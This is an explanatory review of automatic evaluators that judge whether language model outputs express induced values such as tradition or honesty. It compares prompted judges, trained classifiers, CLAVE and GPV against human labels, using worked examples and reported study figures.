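# Automatic metrics for value-consistent behaviour in language models, and how well they match human judgement

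## What does it mean for an output to match an induced value?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting likely continuations, which it learns to do from very large bodies of writing. Companies that build assistants on these models, and researchers who study them, often want the answers to express a particular value, such as honesty, tradition or curiosity. An induced value is one that someone has deliberately tried to make a model express. Checking whether the attempt worked can mean reading thousands of answers, so people usually use an evaluator, an automatic system that assigns value labels or scores to a text. Some evaluators, called judges, are general language models that follow written instructions. Others, called classifiers, are models trained only to label text.

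Suppose a developer instructs an assistant to express honesty, and a user asks whether to leave a secure job for a friend's new company. The assistant replies that it cannot know how the company will do, that six months of savings looks thin for a business without customers, and that the user should stay in the job for now. Raters could disagree about whether this reply expresses honesty. A rater who takes honesty to mean being open about the assistant's own limits will point to the first statement. Another, who takes it to mean telling people what they would rather not hear, will point to the remark about savings. A third may think the reply expresses only prudence.

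Published definitions differ just as much. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) told their human raters that a text shows honesty when it mentions the assistant's limitations or capabilities. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) gave people and models a value survey that defines "honest" as being genuine and sincere. In the psychological theory in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), honesty is one survey item under benevolence, the care people have for those close to them, rather than a separate value.

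### Four questions about one answer

Even with a settled definition, asking whether an output matched can mean asking whether the target value (the induced value that a test should detect) is present in the text, whether the text supports or opposes that value, how strongly it does so, or whether the reader likes the result.

Arora and colleagues had each rater read a conversation and tick which of four values (the target and three distractors), if any, the assistant's reply reflected. Under the guidelines, raters were not to tick open-mindedness just because a reply seemed closed-minded. This rule ensures that ticks record only the presence of a value, but it also means that an unticked box doesn't show whether the reply was hostile to open-mindedness or just had no bearing on it.

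A text can be about a value but take a stance against it, as an essay mocking family customs does with tradition. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) point out that some value detectors mark only whether a value is present, while others distinguish support, neutrality and opposition, and so can label a text benevolent, neutral or malevolent. Their own detector returned 1 for support, 0 for neutrality and -1 for opposition, but they then counted both neutral and opposed texts as lacking the value. This is a fair simplification for testing whether a prompt adds a value, but it hides cases where the prompt turns the text against that value.

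A reply's stance also depends on whose value is being considered. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They sorted replies by how they treated the *user's* values, on a scale from strong support through reframing to strong resistance. A reply that refuses to help a user deceive someone resists the user's value while supporting honesty.

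Measuring how strongly a response expresses a value requires a finer scale. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had a judge rate each response from 1 ("not like this concept at all") to 6 ("very much like this concept") for every value on a fixed list. They told the judge not to count naming a value as evidence, so a response that claims to support benevolence gets a low rating unless it recommends caring for or helping somebody in particular. However, a strength scale does not determine stance, since text that attacks tradition and text that never touches on it both have to be rated at the bottom of this one.

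Of the four, liking is the easiest to measure by accident. In one of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test scenarios, a person has been offered a six-month funded residency but also coordinates medication drop-offs for three older neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins. The unmodified model recommended staying home, emphasising care and dependability. Versions steered toward achievement and self-direction recommended the residency. Many readers will prefer the advice to stay, but this doesn't affect whether the other advice expressed achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore told their human raters to ignore whether they agreed with the recommendation and how important the value was to them personally. For the same reason, they did not ask users whether a response reflected their values, since the answer would also depend on what else they liked about the response.

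### Expressing a value and holding one

All four questions are about a text. Value expression means the values a text shows or promotes, as distinct from the values its author holds. In people the two are usually loosely correlated. Nobody can assume the same of models, because a developer can change one line of instructions and have a system that praised obedience write in praise of rebellion.

The studies here mostly avoid claiming that models hold values of their own. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. They identify values from observable patterns, without making claims about the model's intrinsic properties. This approach borrows from revealed preference, the idea in economics that people's choices show their priorities whether or not they state them. For example, if a user complains that a job does not fit and the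 assistant suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses personal agency without using the phrase. Arora and colleagues likewise say that AI systems lack human agency and beliefs but do produce value-laden language, which is worth studying for its effect on the people who read it.

Questionnaires measure the attitudes a model states. Shen and colleagues gave five models 56 value statements and had each model rate, from -2 to 2, how far it agreed that AI assistants should align with them. They averaged the ratings over eight wordings of each question. A model may endorse "honest" on such a form and then flatter a user who asks for advice, so questionnaire results cannot replace scores of what the model's answers express.

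An output can match a target value even if the induction did not cause the match, because assistants express some default values, such as empathy, in most answers without being asked to. Abbo and Belpaeme therefore compared the prompt they were testing with a plain prompt that named no value. Under the plain prompt, their model scored 0.81 out of 1 for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and 0.39 for self-direction. Some of that gap came from the test dialogues, because the detector found universalism in 598 of the 1,000 dialogues and self-direction in 310 before the model added its responses.

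### The Schwartz circle and the open lists

An evaluator also needs a list of values to choose from, and researchers use two kinds. The older kind comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. He listed ten in 1992, and in 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same range of goals into 19 values.

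| Value | What it aims at | Values in the 19-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
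| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values are arranged in a circle according to how compatible they are when a person tries to act on two of them in a single decision. Defying an authority serves both self-direction and stimulation, so those two are next to each other, but it violates conformity, which is across the circle from them. The values fall into four larger groups. Openness to change is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence,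 universalism). Hedonism is on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism as ones that people nearly everywhere experience.

Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle of values to the continuum of colours, because the boundaries between values, like the one between blue and green, are partly a matter of convenience. Two careful raters may therefore label a text differently without disagreeing about anything in it. For example, advice to speak one's mind at work probably expresses some stimulation as well as self-direction, and each rater may choose a different one. The evidence for the circle also comes from people, including the 2012 study's questionnaires from 6,059 respondents in ten countries. Whether values in model-written texts follow the same pattern is a separate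 empirical question.

Open lists are built from the values found in the outputs. Huang and colleagues took 308,210 conversations in which the answers called for judgement and had Claude write a short label for each value the assistant expressed, which produced 3,307 distinct labels. They grouped these under five headings: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and clarity in 16.6%. Every Schwartz value seemed to have some equivalent among the labels, but few of the human frameworks they looked at covered labels such as "logical coherence", which are common in the work people give to an assistant. An open list also keeps distinctions that a fixed list loses, such as those between patient autonomy, team autonomy and learner autonomy.

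The drawback is that the labels have no definitions. In Huang and colleagues' parallel list of values that users state, the ten most common include both "clarity" and "clear communication", and both "accuracy" and "precision". A score that counts exact labels would treat each pair as two values.

Arora and colleagues argue that human survey values should not be used for chat models because they presuppose an agent with coherent preferences about how the world should be, are hard to interpret, and do not show up easily in conversational text. Their example is a survey item in which the respondent claims to enjoy life's pleasures and want luxury. They instead define AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in its writing. They picked 15 from an open list, including empathy, honesty, curiosity and privacy, as well as undesirable traits such as deception and violence.

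Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose the Schwartz values because each has a clear definition that a judge can apply, their circular arrangement shows which values trade off against each other, and a tested questionnaire can measure what a given person cares about. The questionnaire matters to them because they want to fit advice to a person's value profile, which is a score for each value in a fixed set. They add that any well-defined list of values would work with their method.

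The objection of Arora and colleagues seems stronger against the questionnaire items than against the values behind them. It is odd to ask a chatbot whether it craves luxury, but reasonable to ask whether its holiday advice promotes pleasure over thrift. Schwartz labels are, however, poorly suited to a developer who wants to know whether an assistant was clear. The two lists suit different purposes, and a result from one does not carry over to the other just because both use the word "value".

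### How a value gets into the output

*Prompting* puts the value into the instructions given to the model with the user's message. Abbo and Belpaeme told their model to "Generate a short response that aligns with the value", inserting the value's name. Poole and Jahanbakhsh supplied two target values with their definitions, listed up to two lower-priority values for contrast, and told the model not to name the target values in its response. Arora and colleagues told the model to express the target value explicitly. An evaluator that reacts to value words will score responses from these last two designs very differently. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, so its effect ends when the instruction is removed.

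*Fine-tuning on preference pairs* changes the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. Arora and colleagues pooled four existing sets of such pairs and used a language model to label the values in every response. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed it, and swapped the marks if that response had been rejected, so that training always rewarded the value. The resulting sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. It minimizes -log σ(β[r(preferred) - r(rejected)]), where r is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under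 the old one, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used DPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. They trained one add-on for each Schwartz value.

*Activation steering* works while the model is writing. At each step, the model turns the text so far into activations, long lists of numbers that pass through a series of layers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran pairs of short advice responses through the model, one expressing a value and one not, and used the differences to extract a direction for that value at each layer. During generation, they added this direction to the activations in a band of middle-to-late layers, so that h became h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. For two values, they added both directions. The prompt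 doesn't need to mention the value, and the model's weights don't change. Steering too strongly makes the text less coherent, which is partly why they stopped at two values.

Researchers also combine the methods, as both of these teams did by adding a value prompt to a fine-tuned model.

### Reliability and construct validity

A score is reliable if it stays much the same when someone repeats the measurement or changes something that should not matter. Arora and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and compared how often each value appeared in the output. The frequencies at three other temperatures each correlated at 0.998 with those at their standard setting, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The frequencies are very stable, but this does not show that the evaluator identifies values correctly, because they would be just as stable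 if it mistook a warm tone for empathy every time.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after, and establishing it takes more than one kind of evidence. Schwartz and colleagues provide an example from a questionnaire on values. Of the original ten values, tradition had the least internally consistent items. Some were about keeping customs and others about being humble, so humility became a separate value. They also tested what each value predicts. In data from Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not, a difference that a single "security" score would have hidden.

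None of that evidence transfers to a judge reading chatbot answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh note that the Schwartz values are well validated as self-reports, but that inferring them from text is a separate and harder task. Researchers usually compare the judge with human labels instead, which helps only as far as the labels capture the value. If raters and judge both learn that honesty means mentioning the assistant's limitations, they may agree almost perfectly, but both will give the top score to a reply that opens with a modest disclaimer and then tells the user a comforting falsehood.

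## How does a prompted language model turn a response into a value score?

A judge model outputs only text, so researchers use a program to get a score from it. The program inserts the response into a prompt template, which also specifies an answer format, such as a comma-separated list or one number per value, so that the program can extract the judgement from the output. Designs differ in the kind of answer they request, and they can give different results for the same text.

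Suppose a developer instructs an assistant to express the value of tradition. A user writes that her father wants her to take over the bakery he inherited from his father, but a research institute has offered her a year's work on a ship. The assistant replies: "Your family's bakery is a tradition to be proud of. Take the job on the ship, even though it means breaking with that tradition. Call your father every Sunday, because he will miss you."

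The exchange is invented and no judge has scored it, but the way each design works suggests whether it would probably score the reply as expressing tradition.

| Design | What the judge returns | Likely verdict on tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Open extraction | Value labels in its own words | Found, as "respect for tradition" |
| Closed list | A mark for each value on a fixed list | Present, but secondary |
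| Detection, then stance | Absent, -1, 0 or 1 for each listed value | -1 (opposed), or absent |
| Graded scale | A rating from 1 to 6 for each value | 1 or 2 |
| Pairwise choice | The stronger of two responses, or a tie | Win or loss, depending on the other response |

### Open extraction

Huang and colleagues first filtered about 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, rate each on a four-level scale, from questions with a verifiable answer, such as the capital of France, to questions that depend entirely on personal values, such as whether to change careers. They kept the top two levels, 44% of the conversations, because the rest were unlikely to contain value judgements.

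A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read the whole transcript of each remaining conversation. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant endorsed the user's values and helped to achieve them, promoted values through its own choices and framing, brought in considerations the user had not mentioned, or redirected a request. The larger model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, then listed the values in one to four words each, or wrote "none" if it found no clear value. It named an average of four values per conversation and found none in 1.4% of conversations.

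To protect users' privacy, the researchers dropped any label that came from only one or a few conversations. They grouped the remaining 3,307 labels by meaning into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally the five headings. A language model drafted the clusters' names and descriptions, and people corrected them.

For the bakery reply, this judge might write "personal autonomy, family connection, respect for tradition". A developer who counts labels would take the last one as a success even if the reply praised tradition in one sentence and overrode it in the next, because the list doesn't show whether the reply follows or overrides each value. A missing label is also hard to interpret, since the judge might have written "family heritage" instead.

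When Huang and colleagues checked the labels by hand, they noticed a different problem with text written on request. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion clearly shapes what the assistant writes, but whether it should count as one of the assistant's values is debatable. The reviewers found this harder to decide for text meant for real use, such as marketing copy, than for short stories.

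They also struggled to separate ordinary helpfulness from the exceptional kind, and decided to keep such default values in the results because these make up a large part of what the assistant expresses. That is reasonable in a survey of everything an assistant expresses, but the labels don't tell a developer which values came from an instruction. (Here Claude was also labelling Claude's own conversations, which is a separate difficulty.)

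### Closed lists

With a closed list, the researchers choose the values and the judge only decides which of them apply. The list can contain just one value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared what happens inside a model when it expresses a value with and without being prompted to. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort responses by whether they expressed a given Schwartz value, and took its steering direction from the difference between the two groups. A misclassified response would therefore distort the steering as well as the count of responses that expressed the value.

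Poole and Jahanbakhsh's classifier, which is a prompted model despite its name, scores a text on each of the 19 Schwartz values. It gives a 1 if the value is central or clearly implied, 0.5 if there is a partial or related signal, and 0 if the value is irrelevant. They applied it to users' questions, to decide which values the advice should target, and to the short sample answers in their test scenarios. For the sample answers, three OpenAI models each had to pick exactly one primary value and at most four secondary ones, and a majority vote decided each mark.

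The limit of five stops a judge from finding a trace of every value in every text. It also means a text that weights two values equally still gets only one primary value.

In the bakery reply, the primary value would probably be self-direction, with tradition marked as secondary. If the assistant had told the user to keep the bakery, tradition would probably have been primary. A secondary mark doesn't mean that the reply opposes tradition, since a reply that mildly supported tradition could get the same mark. The judge also cannot record a value that is missing from the list.

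### Detection followed by stance

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) examines whether models give advice that fits the values they claim they would encourage. This requires identifying the direction of each value as well as its presence, so the paper's method, ValueJudge, splits the work between two prompts.

In the detection stage, GPT-4.1-mini receives the text and definitions of the ten Schwartz values, and lists the values present. In the stance stage, the larger GPT-4.1 receives the same text with only the detected values and their definitions. It scores each value 1 if the final recommendation favours acting on it, -1 if the recommendation goes against it, and 0 if the text discusses the value without favouring or opposing it. Unlisted values count as absent. Both models run at temperature zero to limit randomness.

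The judge may label a value as present only if the advice uses it as a reason, a consideration or a trade-off, and removing it would change the recommendation. The judge must leave out any value it is less than 80% confident about. Rakshit and colleagues preferred precision (the share of the judge's labels that are correct) to recall (the share of the values present that the judge finds).

The rules for stance are cautious too. Advice that only lists talking to a manager, looking for a new job and improving the current one gets 0 for achievement. A judge that is unsure between 1 and 0 must choose 0.

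ValueJudge should score the bakery reply 1 for self-direction and -1 for tradition, which would show the developer that the assistant did the opposite of what it was instructed to do. However, the reply gets the -1 only if the judge first detects tradition in it, and the instructions for the detection stage conflict. Under the deletion test, tradition is absent, because the reply would still recommend the ship without its remarks about tradition. But one of the worked examples in the same prompt puts safety first "even if it means limiting your freedom", and its model answer lists self-direction alongside security, although freedom is what the advice gives up. A judge will therefore detect tradition in the bakery reply if it follows the example, but not if it follows the deletion test.

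This affects opposed values in general, because advice rarely depends on the value it overrides. The worked examples in the stance prompt also show when to give 1 and 0, but not -1. A low count of opposed values from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that the texts contain few.

By design, the stance stage doesn't measure strength and is based only on the final recommendation. A mild suggestion to respect a custom and an order to respect it no matter what therefore both get 1. The Sunday phone calls are for the father's sake but don't decide the question of the ship, so ValueJudge would probably leave out benevolence, although open extraction would probably pick up "family connection".

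### Graded scales

Poole and Jahanbakhsh found their three-level marks too coarse for comparing a response with a person's value profile, so they used their ratings from 1 to 6 instead. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, produces these ratings and is given short definitions of all 19 values. They took the scale from the questionnaire that people had filled in, so that the ratings of the text and of the person would have the same form. Han and colleagues let models answer the items of a values questionnaire in free text and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 10.

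The bakery reply would get a 1 or 2 for tradition, because naming a value doesn't raise the rating and the advice goes against tradition. The rating doesn't show that the reply recommended breaking with tradition. A five-label scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns" would show this, because the reply would probably get one of the two "opposes" labels. But that scale gives the same middle label to a reply that weighs tradition without reaching a conclusion and a reply about train times.

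Finer scales also require the judge to make distinctions that it may not make consistently. In another part of their study, Rakshit and colleagues asked a model how far it would encourage each value in a given situation, and compared three-point and five-point scales. Rewording the prompt mostly changed how strongly the model answered, and seldom whether it encouraged or discouraged the value. They kept the three-point scale. That test concerned stated values, but a judge rating somebody else's text may well be inconsistent in the same way.

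Some sets of labels look ordered but don't form a scale. To describe how Claude treated users' values, Huang and colleagues gave the judge seven options: strong support, mild support, neutral acknowledgement, reframing, mild resistance, strong resistance and no values. Reframing, in which the assistant accepts the user's concern but redirects it, has no obvious place between support and resistance. The instructions also count any refusal, at any point in the conversation, as strong resistance, so an assistant that declines because it cannot open a file would get the same label as one that objects to a fraud.

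### Choosing between two responses

Han and colleagues tested their steering on invented dilemmas in which two values conflict. For each dilemma, they generated one response with steering toward a value and one without, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the two. They recorded each comparison as a win, tie or loss for the steered response and averaged the results over the ten Schwartz values.

A comparison like this doesn't require the judge to distinguish a 3 from a 4. It also deals fairly well with values the model expresses by default, because the same model wrote both responses. If both are equally empathetic, the empathy gives neither an advantage.

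But the verdict only shows which of two replies expresses tradition more, not whether either one expresses it. Suppose the assistant, without the instruction about tradition, had told the baker's daughter, "Take the job on the ship. A year at sea will teach you more than ten years behind a counter." A judge asked which reply expresses tradition more would probably choose the one that calls the bakery a tradition to be proud of. The developer would then record a win for tradition, even though that reply recommends breaking with it. The same reply would lose to one that urged her to stay.

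Pairwise comparisons also need a rule for ties. Han and colleagues reported ties alongside wins and losses, while Rakshit and colleagues, who used human raters, left them out of the win rate. This choice can change the win rate substantially. With 14 wins, 6 losses and 80 ties, it is 14% if ties count towards the total and 70% if they don't.

### What the prompt has to settle

After a design is chosen, the prompt writer still has several decisions to make, so two judges with the same design can differ.

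The first step is to define the value. Rakshit and colleagues revised their definitions after comparing the judge's labels with those of human annotators, mostly by adding exclusions. Under their definition of stimulation, trying something new counts only if excitement or challenge is itself the goal, so the bakery reply wouldn't qualify, even though a year on a research ship is novel. They also ruled out general kindness as a sign of benevolence and general politeness as a sign of conformity. Without these exclusions, a polite assistant could score on both values in almost every reply. The drawback is that "benevolence" now has a narrower meaning than in the questionnaires, covering only advice in which the welfare of a particular close person is a central reason.

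The prompt must also specify whether a response has to state a value explicitly for it to count. Huang and colleagues wrote a second version of their extraction prompt that accepted only values the assistant explicitly stated, and excluded the ordinary politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant. In one of the public chatbot conversations they used to illustrate both versions, a user wanted shorter product titles for an online shop. The main prompt returned "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence", and the stated-values prompt returned "none". In another, a user wanted proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and the assistant presented both sides and recommended asking a scholar. Both prompts returned epistemic humility and deference to expertise, but only the main one also returned neutrality and religious respect.

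Small differences in a prompt's wording can change the results considerably. Huang and colleagues prompted one judge to list only the values users stated directly, and it found at least one in 45.1% of conversations. The judge that labelled support and resistance was told to consider values the user "expresses or strongly implies", and it found values to respond to in 64.3%. The conversations came from the same sample, so the broader wording probably explains much of the gap.

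For an induced value, whether the judge gives credit for naming the value determines what the developer rewards. With that credit, an assistant will score higher if it recites "I value tradition" before giving its usual advice. Withholding the credit avoids this, but the judge can then miss honest statements of principle, such as an explanation that the assistant is presenting several views because balanced information helps people decide.

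Judges also differ in how much context they see. The judge in Huang and colleagues read the whole conversation, whereas the ValueJudge prompts include only the text being judged, without the user's question. This fits the instruction not to infer values from the situation, for example by assuming that any advice about a family must involve benevolence. The bakery reply mentions the tradition it overrides. If it had said only "Take the job on the ship and call him on Sundays", nothing in it would have shown that a family custom was at stake, so a judge without the question would have had no grounds for detecting tradition, let alone opposition to it. A judge with the question could detect both, but might also attribute to the assistant values that only the user had expressed.

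The prompt and the program that processes its output have to distinguish "neutral" from "absent". Rakshit and colleagues use 0 when a text discusses a value without taking a side, and a separate symbol when the text doesn't involve the value. They kept the two apart when they checked whether values in a model's written reasoning reappeared in its advice. They merged them when they compared the advice with the model's statements about which values it would encourage, so a statement of neutrality about tradition matched advice that didn't involve tradition at all. Keeping the two separate lets a developer distinguish an assistant that discussed the target value without taking a side from one that ignored the instruction.

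Huang and colleagues found that Claude acknowledged the user's values neutrally in 9.6% of conversations, and that in roughly 36% the user expressed no values to respond to. If both cases shared a single "neutral" label, Claude would appear neutral in about 45% of conversations, even though the user had expressed no values in most of them.

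## What do trained evaluators and measurement pipelines do differently?

A prompted judge relies on its instructions to describe a value. A trained evaluator instead learns to recognise the value from labelled examples, and a measurement pipeline divides the task among several models. Both approaches came after the simpler method of counting words.

### From word lists to trained classifiers

Psychologists drew up lists of words that suggest each value, and a program scored a text by how often those words appeared. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) shows how one set of these lists, the Personal Values Dictionary, produces errors on a text about school. The writer enjoys a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam, which suggests achievement, but uses no word from the achievement list. The program counts "goal" and "friendly",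 although they describe the writer's deskmate. It also counts "money" towards power when the writer mentions picking some up.

Classifiers avoid some of these mistakes because they process whole sentences. Research on them grew around ValueEval, a competition to identify the human values behind arguments. Its current dataset, Touché24-ValueEval, has about 74,000 sentences, and annotators marked which of the 19 Schwartz values each one attains or constrains. A typical classifier is built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that converts a sentence into numbers instead of writing text. A final layer turns those numbers into a probability for each value, and values above a threshold count as present. The classifier learns how annotators applied each value from the labelled sentences, so it needs no written definitions.

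But people wrote those sentences, and a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question looks quite different. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) therefore collected 5,000 model responses to 2,500 questions designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, labelled each response under five different prompts, marking 58 detailed value items as supported (1), opposed (-1) or unconnected (0). A majority vote combined the five sets of labels. If the labels disagreed too much, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology decided. The paper then converted the item labels into scores for the ten Schwartz values.

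One question asked how much hitmen cost. A response that quoted prices got -1 for conformity and security but 1 for achievement, apparently because it completed the task. By that standard, almost any helpful answer expresses achievement, so a developer trying to induce achievement would struggle to detect an effect.

Yao and colleagues then trained several models to reproduce the labels. Each model received a value's definition along with the question and response, and returned -1, 0 or 1, so scoring a response on all ten values took ten passes. The best model, Llama-2-7B, matched 83.2% of the test-set labels, and the much smaller DeBERTa-large matched 82.7%. Llama's accuracy was 94.4% for stimulation but only 63.0% for benevolence. Stimulation rarely appears in the data, so a model could probably score well on it by nearly always predicting 0.

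These figures mostly measure how well a small model can imitate GPT-4, since GPT-4 produced most of the labels. The three annotators agreed much more when they corrected GPT-4's labels than when they labelled from scratch. Yao and colleagues took this as support for the labels, but people who see the same suggestion tend to agree more whether or not the suggestion is right.

### Classifiers in 2026

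Recent work on this line tries to use the Schwartz circle itself. Most classifiers decide on each value separately, so nothing stops them from labelling a sentence with two values from opposite sides of the circle on weak evidence. In *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), published in July, a DeBERTa classifier first gives its 19 probabilities as usual. A second program, the decoder, then compares possible sets of labels and picks the set with the highest score:

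score = Σ uₖ + Σ (0.1 Nᵢⱼ - 0.2 Oᵢⱼ)

The first sum runs over the values in the set, and uₖ measures how far value k's probability is above or below its threshold. The second sum runs over pairs of values in the set. N is positive for values within two steps of each other on the circle, and O is 1 for values at least eight steps apart (the maximum is nine). An opposing pair can therefore stay in the set only if the evidence for both values is strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

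The decoder changed the labels of only 2.45% of the test sentences. Macro-F1, which combines precision with the share of true labels found and averages the result over the values, rose only from 0.293 to 0.294 out of 1. Yeste and Rosso chose the settings to keep this figure steady. Their measure of how badly the labels clash with the circle fell from 0.563 to 0.548, and the fall almost disappeared when they shuffled the order of the values. That control is weaker than it looks, because the measure is also based on the real circle and so favours a decoder that uses it.

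The classifier's macro-F1 of 0.29 is the more important number for anyone choosing an evaluator, because a score this low means that many individual labels are wrong or missing. The task is hard, since half of the sentences express no value and some values are very rare (humility appears in 0.24% of sentences). A prompted model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored even lower, at 0.243 when given definitions of the values and 0.240 when also told about the circle. As Yeste and Rosso acknowledge, the comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on about 45,000 sentences from the same dataset. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about the strongest judges available now.

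Induced values raise two further difficulties. Yeste and Rosso merged "attained" and "constrained" into a single "present" label, so the bakery reply would count as expressing tradition even though it recommends breaking with tradition. The decoder would also penalise labelling that reply with both tradition and self-direction, which are on opposite sides of the circle, although the reply is about the conflict between them.

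### CLAVE: a large model and a small one

*CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) aims to fix two failures. Prompted models adapt badly to value definitions that differ from what they learned in training. For example, GPT-4 recognised ordinary safety risks well but misjudged benevolence in a response that recommended a light beer for a six-year-old. Small trained models learn a new definition from examples but can misjudge a response when it is reworded. A trained Llama model correctly judged a response that began "Take a break and regroup" but misjudged a paraphrase that began "Take a moment to relax and reassess".

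CLAVE divides the work between two models:

1. A large model, GPT-4, receives the value's definition, the situation and the response. It writes one or more short "value concepts", which describe the behaviour that matters for the value in general terms and leave out the details of the situation.
2. A program compares each concept with a pool of concepts from the training examples. If the closest one is similar enough (above 0.7 on a similarity score), the program substitutes it, so that the small model mostly gets wording it has seen before.
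3. A small model, fine-tuned on human labels, receives only the definition and the concepts. It decides whether the response supports the value, opposes it or has nothing to do with it.

Both versions of the "regroup" reply produced the same concept, about recommending a calm approach to people who don't do their jobs, so CLAVE gave both the same correct verdict. For the bakery reply, the concept might be "encouraging someone to choose her own career over a family business", and the small model could learn to infer opposition to tradition from that. However, the small model doesn't receive the reply itself. If GPT-4 wrote "expressing pride in a family tradition" instead, the small model could not detect the mistake.

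To test this, Yao and colleagues assembled more than 13,000 examples covering 14 social risks, the ten Schwartz values and the five moral foundations (concerns from moral psychology, such as fairness and loyalty). Each example's label was the majority vote of three annotators. For each set of values, one test used examples from the same source as the training data. A second used altered versions, some reworded without changing the value and others minimally edited to reverse it. A third used examples from a different source. The table gives the percentage of labels that each evaluator matched on the risks and the Schwartz values.

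| Evaluator | Risks: same source | Risks: altered | Risks: new source | Schwartz: same source | Schwartz: altered | Schwartz: new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, plain prompt | 84.9 | 81.2 | 89.6 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 83.6 | 68.6 | 22.4 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 77.7 |
| CLAVE with Llama-2-7B | 85.0 | 78.8 | 85.4 | 69.9 | 82.1 | 83.7 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 76.5 | 53.5 | 76.3 | 70.9 | 76.2 |
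| CLAVE with Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 84.0 | 88.7 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Crowd workers | 86.0 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 60.2 | 68.7 | 88.9 |

The results show both failures. The prompted model did well on risks but matched barely half of the Schwartz labels from the original source. The fine-tuned Llama matched only 22.4% of the risk labels from a new source, worse than guessing between the two possible answers. CLAVE raised that figure to 85.4%.

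Fine-tuned Mistral alone, however, was slightly better than CLAVE with Mistral on familiar examples of both risks and Schwartz values. On altered examples of the moral foundations, adding the concepts lowered Mistral's accuracy from 93.7% to 88.7%. CLAVE is therefore most useful when the responses to be scored differ from the training examples, as they usually do if a developer keeps changing the model or the prompts.

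Some of the Schwartz figures may be misleading. Three methods that combined several prompted judgements all scored exactly 82.35% on the new source, but between 16% and 41% on the original source. The most likely explanation is that one label dominates the new source and all three methods mostly returned it. If so, CLAVE's 82.5% on that source is less impressive than it seems. Crowd workers who followed the same guidelines as the original annotators matched only 60.2% of the Schwartz labels, so an evaluator that beats them may have learned the original annotators' habits rather than a better understanding of the values.

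CLAVE needs fairly little labelled data. Yao and colleagues say fewer than 100 labelled examples per value are enough, although the training set behind the Schwartz results has 2,463 examples for ten values, or about 250 each. CLAVE's lead over a fine-tuned Llama was largest with only 10 or 20 examples. Concepts still improved the small models on altered and unfamiliar examples when ChatGPT, a weaker model, wrote them instead of GPT-4, which suggests that writing a good concept is easier than judging the value.

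### Generative Psychometrics for Values

CLAVE judges a single response, whereas Ye and colleagues designed Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV) to profile whoever wrote a body of text, whether a blogger or a language model. GPV is meant to resemble a questionnaire whose items come from the text itself.

GPV cuts the text into chunks of about 250 tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites each chunk as "perceptions", short, self-contained statements that each express one of the author's attitudes. A second model, ValueLlama, then predicts whether each perception is relevant to each value and whether it supports or opposes that value. If the perception is relevant and either supports or opposes the value, its score is the probability of "support" minus the probability of "oppose". Otherwise, it gets no score for that value. The author's score for a value is the average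 of the perception scores for that value.

The bakery reply might yield the perceptions "pride in the family's bakery tradition" and "preference for the research job over the family business". If these scored 0.8 and -0.7 for tradition, the average would be 0.05, which looks like indifference. A prompted judge that scores only the final recommendation would give -1. Averaging makes more sense over hundreds of perceptions than over the two or three in a short reply.

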